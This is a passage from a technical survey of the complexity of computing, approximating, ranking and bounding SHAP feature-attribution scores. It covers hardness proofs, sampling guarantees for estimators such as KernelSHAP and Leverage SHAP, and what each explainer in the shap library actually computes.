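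The paper's threshold is slightly too high. With two players of weight 1 and a quota of 2, neither player is a dummy, but both score 5/18, which is below the paper's threshold of 1/3. A steeper curve and a separate threshold repair the proof. For $N\ge2$ players, let $1/C$ be the smallest weight in the Shapley formula, and choose $k$ so that every output lies within $1/(4C)$ of 0 or 1. A dummy then scores at most $1/(4C)$. Any other player changes some coalition's output by at least 3/4, so it scores at least $3/(4C)$. The threshold $1/(2C)$ lies halfway between these bounds.

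In the game with weights 2, 2 and 1, $C=6$ and the threshold is 1/12, about 0.083. With $k=2\ln 23$, the dummy scores about 0.028 and the other two players about 0.486 each. With an even steeper curve, the scores are so close to the Shapley–Shubik indices that rounding recovers the indices, so this problem is #P-hard as well.

These results concern baseline scores. For independent features, Marzouk and colleagues use the closest string problem, which asks whether some string differs from each of several given strings in at most $k$ places. They build a recurrent ReLU network that accepts exactly the strings that do. Under the uniform distribution, one can use the efficiency identity to compute the number of accepted strings from the scores, and so decide whether any exist. Computing the scores is therefore NP-hard. The voting network gives #P-hardness, because counting the coalitions that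 reach the quota is #P-hard.

### Averages over many inputs

The scores for one prediction give little information about the model as a whole, so people often combine the scores for many inputs. Marzouk and colleagues define a feature's global score as the plain average of its scores over the data distribution. For the models in the middle column of the table, they give polynomial-time algorithms for computing this average for baseline and interventional scores, even when the data distribution is given by a hidden Markov model.

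For interventional scores, however, no algorithm is necessary, because the average is always 0. To see this, average the value function over the explained input $x$:

$$\bar v(S)=\mathbf{E}_{x,z}\big[F(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})\big].$$

Because $x$ and $z$ are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping them gives $\bar v(S)=\bar v(\bar S)$, where $\bar S$ contains the features that are not in $S$. Reversing an order of the features moves those that came before $i$ to after it, and vice versa, so the contribution of $i$ keeps its size but changes sign. The contributions of $i$ therefore cancel when each order is paired with its reverse.

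Conditional scores also average to 0, because averaging $\mathbf{E}[F(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ over $x$ gives $\mathbf{E}[F]$ for every set $S$. The paper's appendix lists computing this average as #P-hard under hidden Markov models, which cannot be right if, as is usually assumed, #P-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

Average baseline scores are more informative. For the lending rule with fair features and the reference input $(0,0,0)$, the average score is 5/24 for income and 1/12 each for the guarantor and the collateral. The three averages add up to 3/8, which is the rule's average output minus its output for the reference input.

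Interventional averages also become useful when the explained inputs and the values filled in for unknown features come from different distributions. For instance, a bank could average the SHAP scores of applicants from one district and fill in unknown features from all applicants. The automaton construction allows this without extra computation because the two distributions enter it separately. But it does not cover the average of the scores' absolute values, a common measure of a feature's overall importance, because taking absolute values is not a linear operation.

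### Tensor networks

In October 2025, Marzouk and colleagues generalised the automaton construction in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*. A tensor network represents a large multi-dimensional table as many small tables that share indices. In a tensor train, the small tables form a chain. The paper covers only interventional scores, which they call marginal.

For general tensor networks, computing these scores is #P-hard, because any AND of ORs can be translated into a tensor network in polynomial time. If both the model and the data distribution are tensor trains, the number of parallel steps grows with the square of the logarithm of the input size, which puts the problem in NC². Tensor trains can represent data sets, Markov chains, hidden Markov models and distributions with independent features. They also include Born machines, which come from quantum physics and obtain probabilities by squaring.

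The proof shows that the Shapley weights form a tensor train. Small "router" tables connect this train to the other tensor trains by passing on either the explained value or the random value of each feature. For 100 features, the tables for the weights alone have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, although most of the entries are 0. So a parallel computation that is fast in theory may require a lot of hardware.

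The same method gives the polynomial-time result for binarized neural networks of bounded width. If the width is unbounded, the scores are hard to compute even for networks with a single hidden layer, because such a network can encode any 3-SAT formula.

If only the width is bounded, the exponent of the running time can still grow with it. Marzouk and colleagues remove this dependence by also bounding $R$, the minimum number of inputs that must agree with a neuron's weights for it to fire in a binarized network. Counting beyond $R$ is unnecessary, so the translation into a tensor train takes time proportional to $R^W$, where $W$ is the width, times a polynomial in the depth and the number of features. With $W=10$ and $R=5$, the first factor is about ten million, however many features there are.

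### Exact algorithms for other models

Recent work has identified several more families of models whose structure makes exact scores feasible to compute. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists methods for models including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

Generalized additive models, which sum one function $f_i$ per feature, are the simplest case. Their interventional scores are $f_i(x_i)-\mathbf{E}[f_i(X_i)]$, whether or not the features are independent, as Bassan and colleagues assume. If the functions are cubic splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, one can compute the averages by integration even when the features are continuous.

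Bassan and colleagues also list explainable boosting machines as #P-hard to score when a feature has too many possible values to enumerate. In these additive models, each $f_i$ is an ensemble of trees. But if the trees only compare the feature with cut-off points, the hardness cannot apply to regression. An ensemble with 1,000 cut-off points is constant on each of at most 1,001 intervals, so its average is a sum of at most 1,001 terms.

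*QuadraSHAP* replaces the sum over subsets with an integral. It computes both baseline scores and interventional scores on a data set for models that multiply one factor per feature, and for sums of such models. Logistic regression is such a model if one explains the odds of approval, $p/(1-p)$, because each feature multiplies the odds by some factor. Scores for logistic regression are simple for the log-odds, take polynomial time for the odds and are #P-hard for the probability.

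Suppose the reference applicant has even odds, one feature of the explained applicant doubles the odds, and another triples them. If $u_j$ is the factor for feature $j$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-t+tu_j)\,dt.$$

The scores are 2 and 3, and they add up to 5, the increase in the odds from 1 to 6.

In a test on a survival-analysis problem with 396,065 features, evaluating the integral with enough points to make it exact took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors.

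Product-kernel methods have a similar structure. They compare an input with each training example by multiplying one similarity factor per feature, then predict a weighted sum of these products. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives an algorithm that computes the scores of all $d$ features in time proportional to $d^2n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The algorithm handles 1,000 features, whereas brute force handles at most 20 in 20 seconds.

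But their scores use yet another rule for unknown features, which replaces the missing similarity factor with 1. In the widely used Gaussian kernel, a factor of 1 means a perfect match, so each training example in effect serves as its own reference input. For example, with one training example of weight 1 and factors of 1/2 and 1/4, the two features' scores are $-5/16$ and $-9/16$. They sum to the prediction, 1/8, minus the output for a perfect match, 1. With many training examples, there is usually no single reference input that gives the same scores. *QuadraSHAP* can instead compute interventional scores for the same models, using one product for each pair of a training example and a row of the data set.

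## Approximating, ranking and bounding scores

Few users of SHAP scores need exact fractions. A data scientist may need only two correct decimal places, and an auditor may only want to know which of two features mattered more. Whether these problems are easier than exact computation depends mostly on how one measures the error. Random sampling can estimate scores to within a fixed amount, such as 0.01, even for many models whose exact scores are #P-hard to compute. Keeping the error small in proportion to the score is hard even for very simple logical formulas.

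### Estimating a score by sampling

The random draws used to show that D-SHAP is in PP can also be used to estimate scores. For a 0/1 model with independent features, each draw consists of a random order of the features and a random input $z$, which supplies the unknown values. The model's output with feature $i$ known, minus its output with feature $i$ unknown, is $-1$, 0 or 1, and the expected value of this difference is $\mathrm{SHAP}(i)$.

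The estimate is the average of this difference over $m$ independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray when every draw lies in a fixed interval. For an interval of width 2,

$$\Pr\big(|\text{estimate}-\mathrm{SHAP}(i)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ if

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

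For an error of $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a failure probability of $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 73,778 draws. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so a model with a thousand features needs no more draws per score than a model with ten. Each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies the number of draws by 100.

For income in the lending rule $X_0$ AND ($X_1$ OR $X_2$), the difference is 1 in 22 of the 48 equally likely draws and 0 in the other 26. The difference is never negative here, which halves the width of the interval, so 18,445 draws are enough.

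The same order and the same $z$ can be used for all the features. A walk starts from $z$ and changes the features to their explained values one at a time, in the chosen order. Each step gives one feature's contribution, and the walk takes $n+1$ runs of the model. To make all $n$ estimates accurate at once, $\delta$ is replaced by $\delta/n$. With 30 features, this requires 141,802 walks, or about 4.4 million runs, compared with $2\times10^{14}$ for brute force.

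The same procedure estimates interventional scores for any distribution from which one can draw inputs, and baseline scores if $z$ is always the reference input. It also works for conditional scores on a data set, where one draws an order but no $z$ and computes both values of $v$ by passing through the rows. Estimating these conditional scores to within 0.01 is easy, although computing them exactly is #P-hard.

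### Thresholds that sampling cannot resolve

An estimate with error below $\varepsilon$ is enough to answer the threshold question correctly if the score is at least $\varepsilon$ away from $t$. Suppose the auditor's limit for the postcode is 0.05. Establishing with 95% confidence that the score is over the limit takes 8,198 draws if the true score is 0.08, and about 738 million if it is 0.0501.

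The hard instances of D-SHAP are therefore those in which the score is very close to the threshold. If the gap is always at least some fixed power of $1/n$, polynomially many draws are enough to decide which side the score is on. The binary search that recovers exact scores from threshold questions has to resolve much smaller gaps. With 30 fair features, its last candidates are about $4\times10^{-22}$ apart, and sampling would need roughly $2\times10^{44}$ draws to distinguish two neighbours.

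Membership in PP does not help here, because the accepting computation paths may exceed half of the total by only one out of exponentially many, and a random sample reliably detects only a clear majority.

Estimates are just as unhelpful for counting satisfying assignments. The efficiency identity gives the count by multiplying a sum of scores by $2^n$, which multiplies the errors too. If each of 30 scores is off by up to 0.01, the count can be off by 322 million. The hardness proof for logistic regression likewise requires about ten decimal digits of the average output for 30 features, and getting them by sampling would take more than $10^{20}$ draws.

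### Relative error

An additive error of 0.01 is harmless for a score of 0.4 but meaningless for a score of 0.0001. Arenas and colleagues therefore ask for a relative guarantee. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a randomized polynomial-time algorithm should return a number $A$ with

$$|A-\mathrm{SHAP}(i)|\le\varepsilon\,|\mathrm{SHAP}(i)|$$

with probability at least 3/4. A fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS, does this for every $\varepsilon$ the user chooses, in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ as well.

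DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) looked like good candidates, because Karp, Luby and Madras found an FPRAS in 1989 for the #P-hard problem of counting their satisfying assignments. Their algorithm adds up the number of assignments that satisfy each AND, which is easy, and then estimates how much of this total is double counting. In the lending rule, written as ($X_0$ AND $X_1$) OR ($X_0$ AND $X_2$), each AND holds for two of the eight assignments, which gives four pairs of an AND and an assignment that satisfies it. The algorithm draws pairs at random and checks whether an earlier AND also holds for the same assignment. This is true of one pair in four, so the count is $4\cdot\tfrac34=3$. With $k$ ANDs, at least one pair in $k$ is not a double count, so a modest sample estimates the fraction of such pairs with small relative error.

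SHAP scores of DNF formulas have no such scheme, and the proof is short. Take a DNF formula $\varphi$ with $n$ fair variables, add a new fair variable $x$, and explain an input with $x=1$ for the model $\varphi$ OR $x$. Once $x$ is known, the output is certainly 1. If only the features in $S$ are known, the model can return 0 only if $x=0$ and $\varphi$ fails, so the contribution of $x$ to $S$ is

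$$\tfrac12\Pr(\varphi\text{ is false}\mid S).$$

If $\varphi$ is true under every assignment, all these contributions are 0, and so is the score. If $\varphi$ is false under some assignment, the contribution to the empty set is positive and no other contribution is negative, so the score is positive.

An algorithm with relative error below 100% must return exactly 0 when the score is 0 and a nonzero value otherwise. It could therefore decide whether a DNF formula is always true, a coNP-complete problem. A randomized algorithm for that problem would also solve SAT. One could use it to build a satisfying assignment one variable at a time and then check the assignment, so the procedure would never wrongly report that a formula is satisfiable. RP is the class of problems with randomized polynomial-time algorithms that err only by answering "no" when the answer is "yes". Arenas and colleagues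 thus show that no relative approximation exists for any $\varepsilon<1$, unless NP = RP. The assumption that NP ≠ RP is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but most theorists believe it too.

These scores can be very small. For example, the formula $X_1$ OR … OR $X_{30}$ is false only when all 30 variables are 0. If the explained input is all ones, the score of $x$ is $1/(31\cdot2^{31})$, or about $1.5\times10^{-11}$. An additive algorithm can return 0 and be correct to ten decimal places, but a relative one must detect the single failing assignment among about a billion.

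This also explains why the counting scheme does not carry over to scores. It estimates how often the formula is true, but the score depends on how often it is false, and subtracting an estimate from 1 does not preserve small relative errors. The Cook reduction from scores to average outputs has the same problem because it subtracts averages from one another.

### Monotone formulas and cliques

The short proof fails for DNF formulas without negations, because only trivial formulas of this kind are always true. Arenas and colleagues still prove the same result for them, even when every AND contains at most two variables. Their proof uses cliques, which are sets of graph nodes that are all joined to one another.

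Give each node of a graph $G$ a variable, and let $\theta(G)$ be the OR of "$a$ AND $b$" over all pairs of nodes that are not joined. An assignment makes $\theta(G)$ false exactly when the nodes it sets to 1 form a clique. As before, add a variable $x$ and explain the all-ones input for $\theta(G)$ OR $x$. The score of $x$, which we can call the clique score of $G$, is then a weighted count of cliques:

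$$c(G)=\frac{1}{2(n+1)}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{1}{\binom nk\,2^{n-k}}\sum_{|S|=k}\#\{\text{cliques that contain }S\}.$$

If $G$ is the path $a$–$b$–$c$, only $a$ and $c$ are not joined, so six sets of nodes are cliques, counting the empty set. The clique score is 5/24.

The PCP theorem, a central result on the hardness of approximation, implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a clique of $m$ nodes from graphs in which every clique has at most $m/3$ nodes. The clique scores of two such graphs may be fairly close, so the proof first magnifies the difference. It replaces each node with $r$ copies that are all joined to one another, and joins copies of different nodes whenever the originals were joined. Each clique of $s$ nodes in the original graph then yields $(2^r-1)^s$ cliques, one for each way of choosing a non-empty set of copies of every node in the clique.

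For a graph with $n$ nodes, the clique score of the enlarged graph is at least

$$\frac{2^{mr}}{(nr+1)\,2^{nr+1}}$$

if the original has a clique of $m$ nodes, and at most

$$\frac{2^{2\lfloor m/3\rfloor r+n}}{2^{nr+1}}$$

if its cliques are all small. With $r=n^2$, the gap outgrows any constant factor. For $n=10$ and $m=3$, the two bounds already differ by a factor of more than $10^{24}$. Even a very crude relative approximation would tell the two cases apart, so again none exists unless NP = RP.

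Negating a model only changes the sign of its scores, and swapping 0 and 1 in every feature does not change them. The result therefore also covers ANDs of two-variable ORs in which all the variables are negated or none are.

In all these proofs the scores are tiny. If a score is at least $s$ in absolute value, an additive error of $\varepsilon s$ is a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$, and sampling achieves it with a number of draws proportional to $1/(\varepsilon s)^2$. In one of the hard cases for data sets, the score is large enough for this to be efficient. Suppose the model returns $X_0$, the explained input is a row with $X_0=1$, and at least one of the $m$ rows has $X_0=0$. Adding $X_0$ to the empty set raises the expected output by at least $1/m$, and adding it to any other set never lowers the expected output, so with $n$ features its score is at least $1/(nm)$. Sampling therefore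 gives an FPRAS for this score, although computing it exactly is #P-hard. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of any natural class of yes/no classifiers in their setting, where features are independent.

### Deciding which of two features scores higher

People often use SHAP scores only to rank features. An oracle that compares two features' scores would be enough to do this without the scores themselves, and sorting 30 features would take a little over a hundred comparisons. But Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can make this comparison, even for negation-free DNF formulas with at most three variables per AND and fair features.

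Their proof turns the comparison into a measuring device. Take two graphs $G$ and $H$ with the same nodes, and consider the model

$$\big(\theta(H)\text{ AND }x\big)\text{ OR }\big(\theta(G)\text{ AND }y\big).$$

For the input in which $x$ and $y$ are 0 and all the nodes are 1, the score of $y$ minus the score of $x$ equals $c(G)-c(H)$. Determining which of $x$ and $y$ has the higher score therefore determines which of the two graphs has the higher clique score.

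Now choose $H$ from a series of graphs whose clique scores are easy to compute. Let $H_t$ consist of $n-t$ nodes that are all joined and $t$ nodes with no connections. Its clique score is

$$c(H_t)=\frac{1}{(t+1)\,2^{t+1}}+\frac{t\,(n+2)}{n(n+1)\,2^{n+1}}.$$

(The published formula has a smaller second term because it omits the single unconnected nodes from the count of all cliques. The argument also works with the correct value.) For eight nodes, the series begins 0.500, 0.125, 0.042, 0.016, 0.007. Every graph with $n$ nodes has a clique score between those of $H_n$ and $H_0$, and consecutive values in the series differ by a factor of at most 4. Comparing $G$ with each $H_t$ therefore gives the clique score of $G$ with a relative error of at most 60%. Unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the score this closely, so none can make the comparisons.

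Ranking features without computing their scores is no easier, because enough comparisons with known quantities determine an unknown score. As with thresholds, though, the hard cases are near-ties. If two scores differ by at least $2\varepsilon$, estimates with errors below $\varepsilon$ put them in the right order. In a typical ranking, sampling can separate the important features from the unimportant ones, but it may not determine the order of features with almost equal scores.

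The counting argument that puts D-SHAP in PP also works for comparing two scores, under the same conditions.

### When the distribution is uncertain

Every score depends on the data distribution, which users usually have to estimate. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, ask how much a score can vary if each feature's probability is known only to lie within an interval. They consider 0/1 classifiers with independent yes/no features, so the possible distributions form a box with one dimension per feature.

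In this setting the score is a polynomial in the probabilities $p_j$, and no probability appears with a power above 1. For the approved applicant $(1,1,1)$ in the lending rule, the polynomials are

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(X_0)=(1-p_0)\Big(1-\tfrac13(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\Big),$$

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(X_1)=\mathrm{SHAP}(X_2)=\tfrac16(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1+2p_0).$$

If all the probabilities but one stay fixed, such a polynomial is a straight line in the remaining one, so moving that probability to one end of its interval never lowers the score. The maximum and minimum therefore both occur at corners of the box. If each probability in the lending rule lies between 0.4 and 0.6, income scores between 0.352 and 0.568, and the guarantor and the collateral each score between 0.048 and 0.132, so income ranks first whatever the true probabilities are within those intervals.

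In other cases, the ranking changes with the feature probabilities. Cifuentes and colleagues consider a classifier that accepts inputs with at most one 1 among three features. They explain the all-zeros input, with the first two features each equal to 1 with probability 1/2. If the third feature equals 1 with probability 3/4, it has the highest score, 0.25 compared with 0.19 for each of the other two. If that probability is 1/4, it has the lowest score, 0.08 compared with 0.15 for each of the others.

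A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, and a search is probably unavoidable. The table lists the exact complexity of five questions about a box when the model is a decision tree. For a decision tree, the score at any single corner can be computed in polynomial time.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the score at least $q$ for some distribution in the box? | NP-complete |
| Is it at most $q$ for some distribution? | NP-complete |
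| Is it positive for one distribution and negative for another? | NP-complete |
| Is it 0 for some distribution? | NP-complete |
| Does one feature score at least as high as another for every distribution? | coNP-complete |

One or two corners are enough to prove a "yes" to any of the first four questions. For a score of 0, the proof is one corner where the score is at most 0 and another where it is at least 0, since the score must pass through 0 somewhere between them. For the last question, a corner where the order is reversed proves a "no".

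The hardness proofs start from the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some $k$ nodes of a graph touch every edge. Each node becomes a feature whose probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and setting it to 0 puts the node into the cover. In the decision tree, each uncovered edge lowers the score by a large amount, while a larger cover lowers it slightly. The score can reach the threshold exactly when $k$ nodes are enough to cover every edge.

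Cifuentes and colleagues tested how much the choice of distribution matters in practice, using a decision tree trained on the California Housing data with eight features reduced to yes/no values. They estimated each probability from five random samples of the data and used the spread of the five estimates as its uncertainty. When each sample contained 12.8% of the data, the full ranking of the features depended on the choice of distribution in 10 of the 20 predictions they examined. With samples of 6.4%, even the top three were uncertain in four predictions.

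The ranking of two features can be certain even when the ranges of their scores overlap. In the lending rule, the guarantor and the collateral have identical ranges, but they tie under every distribution. For one prediction in the housing data, the range for house age overlapped with those of three other features, yet age never ranked below any of them. Comparing two features requires examining the difference between their scores, which is also a polynomial with its extremes at the corners.

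### Guarantees for KernelSHAP and leverage sampling

A walk uses each run of the model for at most two features. KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every evaluation of $v$ for all the features at once. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are the best additive approximation of the value function. Among all numbers $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that add up to $v(\text{all})-v(\emptyset)$, they minimise

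$$\sum_{S}\frac{\big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\big)^2}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

where $S$ ranges over all subsets except the empty and the full one. KernelSHAP draws some of these subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights in the sum, and solves the smaller regression problem.

For many years nobody could say how many subsets this takes. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed the sampling probabilities to get a method they could analyse, Leverage SHAP. It picks a subset size uniformly from 1 to $n-1$, then a random subset of that size. Each subset's probability is proportional to its leverage score in the regression, which measures how much that subset's equation can influence the solution. With 30 features, subsets of size 1 or 29 make up 26% of KernelSHAP's draws and 7% of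 Leverage SHAP's.

With on the order of $n\log(n/\delta)+n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ evaluations of $v$, Leverage SHAP finds numbers whose weighted squared error is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, with probability $1-\delta$. This bounds the quality of the fit, not the scores. Musco and Witter deduce that the estimates $\tilde\phi$ satisfy

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

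where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length of the whole list of scores. The number $\gamma$ compares the error that remains in the best fit with the size of the part that the scores explain. It is 5/36 for the lending rule. It was below 1 for at least three quarters of the predictions on each of four small data sets, but it can be very large for models in which features matter mainly in combination.

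This relative guarantee does not conflict with the hardness results, because it compares the error with the norm of the whole vector of scores. If one feature scores 0.4 and another $10^{-11}$, estimating the second as 0 hardly changes the overall error. Musco and Witter show that a relative guarantee for each feature is NP-hard. They use a value function, described by a circuit, that is 0 everywhere except possibly on one set. Deciding whether any score differs from 0 then amounts to deciding whether the circuit is satisfiable.

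*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first finite-sample guarantee for KernelSHAP itself. It bounds the additive error $\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|$ of the whole list of scores. For the baseline scores of a 0/1 model, where each evaluation of $v$ is one run of the model, the general bound is roughly $n\log n/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ runs for leverage sampling, and at most a further logarithmic factor for KernelSHAP. Sampling by walks may need about $n^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ runs for the same accuracy, since the output can change at every step. If the output changes at most once per walk, as in a voting game, walks need only about $n/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ runs, so regression has no clear advantage in that case.

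These bounds grow in proportion to $1/\delta$, so lowering the failure probability $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies their main term by 50. The same change only doubles the number of draws in Hoeffding's bound.

In experiments by Musco and Witter on eight data sets, Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the KernelSHAP implementation in the widely used shap library. Chen and colleagues found no overall winner among the estimators they compared. In their theory, the bound for KernelSHAP is never worse than the bound for leverage sampling by more than a logarithmic factor, and for some models it is smaller by a factor of about $n/\log n$. Drawing each subset together with its complement reduced the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more, so this seems to matter more than the choice of sampling probabilities.

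*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits an estimator's error into a leading term, which behaves like an ordinary sampling average, and a remainder, whose expected square it bounds. If $v$ is bounded and the leading term has its usual size, on the order of $n\log^4n$ evaluations are enough for KernelSHAP and $n\log^2n$ for Leverage SHAP. *Provably Adaptive Linear Approximation for the Shapley Value and Beyond* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives sharper bounds on the number of evaluations for existing unbiased estimators whose memory use grows linearly with $n$.

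*Shapley Values* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee for KernelSHAP, showing that its errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. This justifies error bars for large samples but does not ensure any accuracy at a particular sample size. The paper also notes that the estimates are exact for an additive value function once the sample contains enough different subsets. In that case the best fit leaves no error and $\gamma$ is 0.

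### Bounds that hold with certainty

All the estimators above can fail with some probability. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes upper and lower bounds that are guaranteed to contain the exact SHAP scores of a neural network. It uses bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification that passes intervals through the network layer by layer to bound its possible outputs. If $\ell(S)\le v(S)\le u(S)$ for every subset $S$ of features, the contribution of feature $i$ to $S$ lies between $\ell(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)$ and $u(S\cup\{i\})-\ell(S)$, and averaging these limits with the Shapley weights bounds the score.

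Such bounds decide a threshold question if $t$ lies outside them, and they decide a comparison between two features if the features' intervals do not overlap. But for classes of networks whose threshold problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method can always make the bounds tight enough to decide the threshold question, unless P = NP.

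## What the hardness results mean for SHAP software

Most people who use SHAP scores get them from shap, an open-source Python library with several programs, called explainers, for different kinds of models. Some explainers return exact scores within seconds for models with hundreds of features. This is consistent with the hardness results, because these explainers compute interventional scores of an output that is a sum of simple parts. For harder cases, the library provides estimates. One of its algorithms for trees computes scores that are neither conditional nor interventional.

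### What each explainer computes

The table describes the main explainers in SHAP 0.52.0, released in May 2026 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). For most of them, the user supplies background data, a set of rows from which the explainer takes the values of unknown features.

| Explainer | Version of the score | Output it explains | Exact? | Complexity of the exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with background data | Interventional | Sum or average over the trees | Yes | Polynomial |
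| Tree, without background data | Its own rule | Sum or average over the trees | Yes, for that rule | Polynomial, but #P-hard for conditional scores |
| Linear | Interventional | Weighted sum | Yes | Simple formula |
| Linear, with correlations | Conditional, Gaussian features | Weighted sum | No | Open as far as the theorems above go |
| Kernel | Interventional | Any output, or its log-odds | No | #P-hard for many models |
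| Permutation | Interventional | Any output | If features interact only in pairs | #P-hard for many models |
| Exact | Interventional | Any output | Yes | Exponential in the number of features |
| Deep | Interventional | Output of a neural network | No | #P-hard for sigmoid networks |

"Exact" here means exact for the given background data, apart from rounding. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows for trees, because the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. The library sometimes uses only a sample of the rows it receives, in which case the scores are exact for the sample but only estimates for the full data. Since version 0.52.0, it logs a message when it does this.

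LinearExplainer uses the formula $w_i(x_i-\mathbf{E}[X_i])$, so it needs only the mean of each feature. It also has an option, which the SHAP documentation now marks as deprecated, that accounts for correlations by assuming the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Suppose the model returns $X_1$, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the input $(1,1)$, the formula gives interventional scores of 1 and 0. Knowing that $X_2=1$ raises the expected value of $X_1$ to 0.8, so the conditional scores are 0.6 and 0.4.

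This calculation needs a conditional expectation for every subset of features, which SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* describes as intractable for more than a few features. The library therefore estimates a matrix from 1,000 samples by default and reuses it for every prediction. The hardness theorems for conditional scores apply to features with finitely many values, so they do not settle whether the Gaussian case is hard.

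KernelExplainer works for any model. According to the SHAP documentation, its default budget for $n$ features is $2n+2048$ evaluations. This is enough to cover all 2,046 nonempty proper subsets of 11 features, but 30 features have about a billion subsets and a budget of only 2,108. Since version 0.47, KernelExplainer selects ten features by default, so a model with 30 features gets at least 20 scores of 0. Taking more samples does not remove this error, and the error guarantees for KernelSHAP do not cover the selection step. Users who want estimates for all features have to change the `l1_reg` setting.

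PermutationExplainer reveals the features in a random order and then in the reverse order. The SHAP documentation notes that one such pair of passes gives exact scores if the model has no interactions among three or more features. When two features interact, PermutationExplainer credits the interaction to the one revealed later. Reversing the order credits it to the other feature, so averaging the two passes gives each feature half, which is its Shapley share. Factorization machines that multiply at most two features at a time therefore need only one pair of passes.

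One feature order and its reverse are not enough to compute exact scores when three features interact. In the lending rule $X_0$ AND ($X_1$ OR $X_2$), the order $X_0,X_1,X_2$ and its reverse give average contributions of 7/16, 1/8 and 1/16, while the exact scores are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. Both lists add up to 5/8. TreeExplainer checks by default that its scores have the right sum, but this check cannot detect errors that move credit between features.

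ExactExplainer goes through all subsets of features in an order that changes as few features as possible from one to the next. The SHAP documentation gives a practical limit of about 15 features that differ from the background data. With 15 features and 100 background rows, ExactExplainer runs the model about 3.3 million times. The developers of shapiq, another Python package, consider 5 to 14 features feasible for the same calculation. ExactExplainer can also handle about 100 features if the user arranges them in a hierarchy of clusters, but it then returns Owen values, which are based only on subsets that respect the clusters. SHAP's *Exact explainer* states that the computation for a balanced hierarchy is on the order of $n^2$.

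DeepExplainer is for neural networks and builds on DeepLIFT, an older method that uses fixed rules to assign contributions neuron by neuron. The SHAP documentation describes the result as an approximation and suggests 100 to 1,000 background rows. Adding rows makes the averages over the background data more accurate, but it does not remove the error from the rules.

Users who want conditional scores can use shapr, an R package that extends KernelSHAP to dependent features. It estimates the scores, and probably no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them exactly on a data set.

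### The two TreeSHAP algorithms

For trees, the shap library uses two algorithms known as TreeSHAP. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) credits them with a major role in making shap the most popular tool of its kind. TreeExplainer uses the interventional algorithm if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent algorithm otherwise, so a user who passes only the model may not know that there was a choice.

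The path-dependent algorithm needs only the number of training rows that reached each node of the tree. It finds the expected output when the features in $S$ are known by working from the root down. If a node tests a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the explained input. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the number of training rows that took each branch.

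Van den Broeck and colleagues show with six rows of data that the result is not the conditional expectation:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Number of rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The tree tests $X_1$ first and then $X_2$. Suppose we know only that $X_2=0$. Three rows have $X_2=0$, two with $X_1=0$ and one with $X_1=1$, so the expected output is $\tfrac23F(0,0)+\tfrac13F(1,0)$. The algorithm instead returns $\tfrac12F(0,0)+\tfrac12F(1,0)$. It weights the branches at $X_1$ equally because three of the six rows went down each one, and it doesn't use $X_2=0$ to update the probability of $X_1$.

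Interventional SHAP would use these weights. But if we know only that $X_1=0$, the algorithm weights the two values of $X_2$ by the counts in that branch, 2/3 and 1/3, which is correct for conditional SHAP and wrong for interventional SHAP. The algorithm adjusts a feature's weights for the known values of features above it in the tree, but not for those of features below it.

The scores can therefore depend on how the tree is structured. An example is a model that returns 1 only if both features are 1, where the input being explained is $(1,1)$.

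| Method | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Interventional | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests $X_1$ first | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests $X_2$ first | 1/4 | 5/12 |

The two features play the same role in the model and in the data, yet the path-dependent algorithm gives a larger score to whichever one the tree tests first. The scores in each of the four rows add up to the correct total, 2/3.

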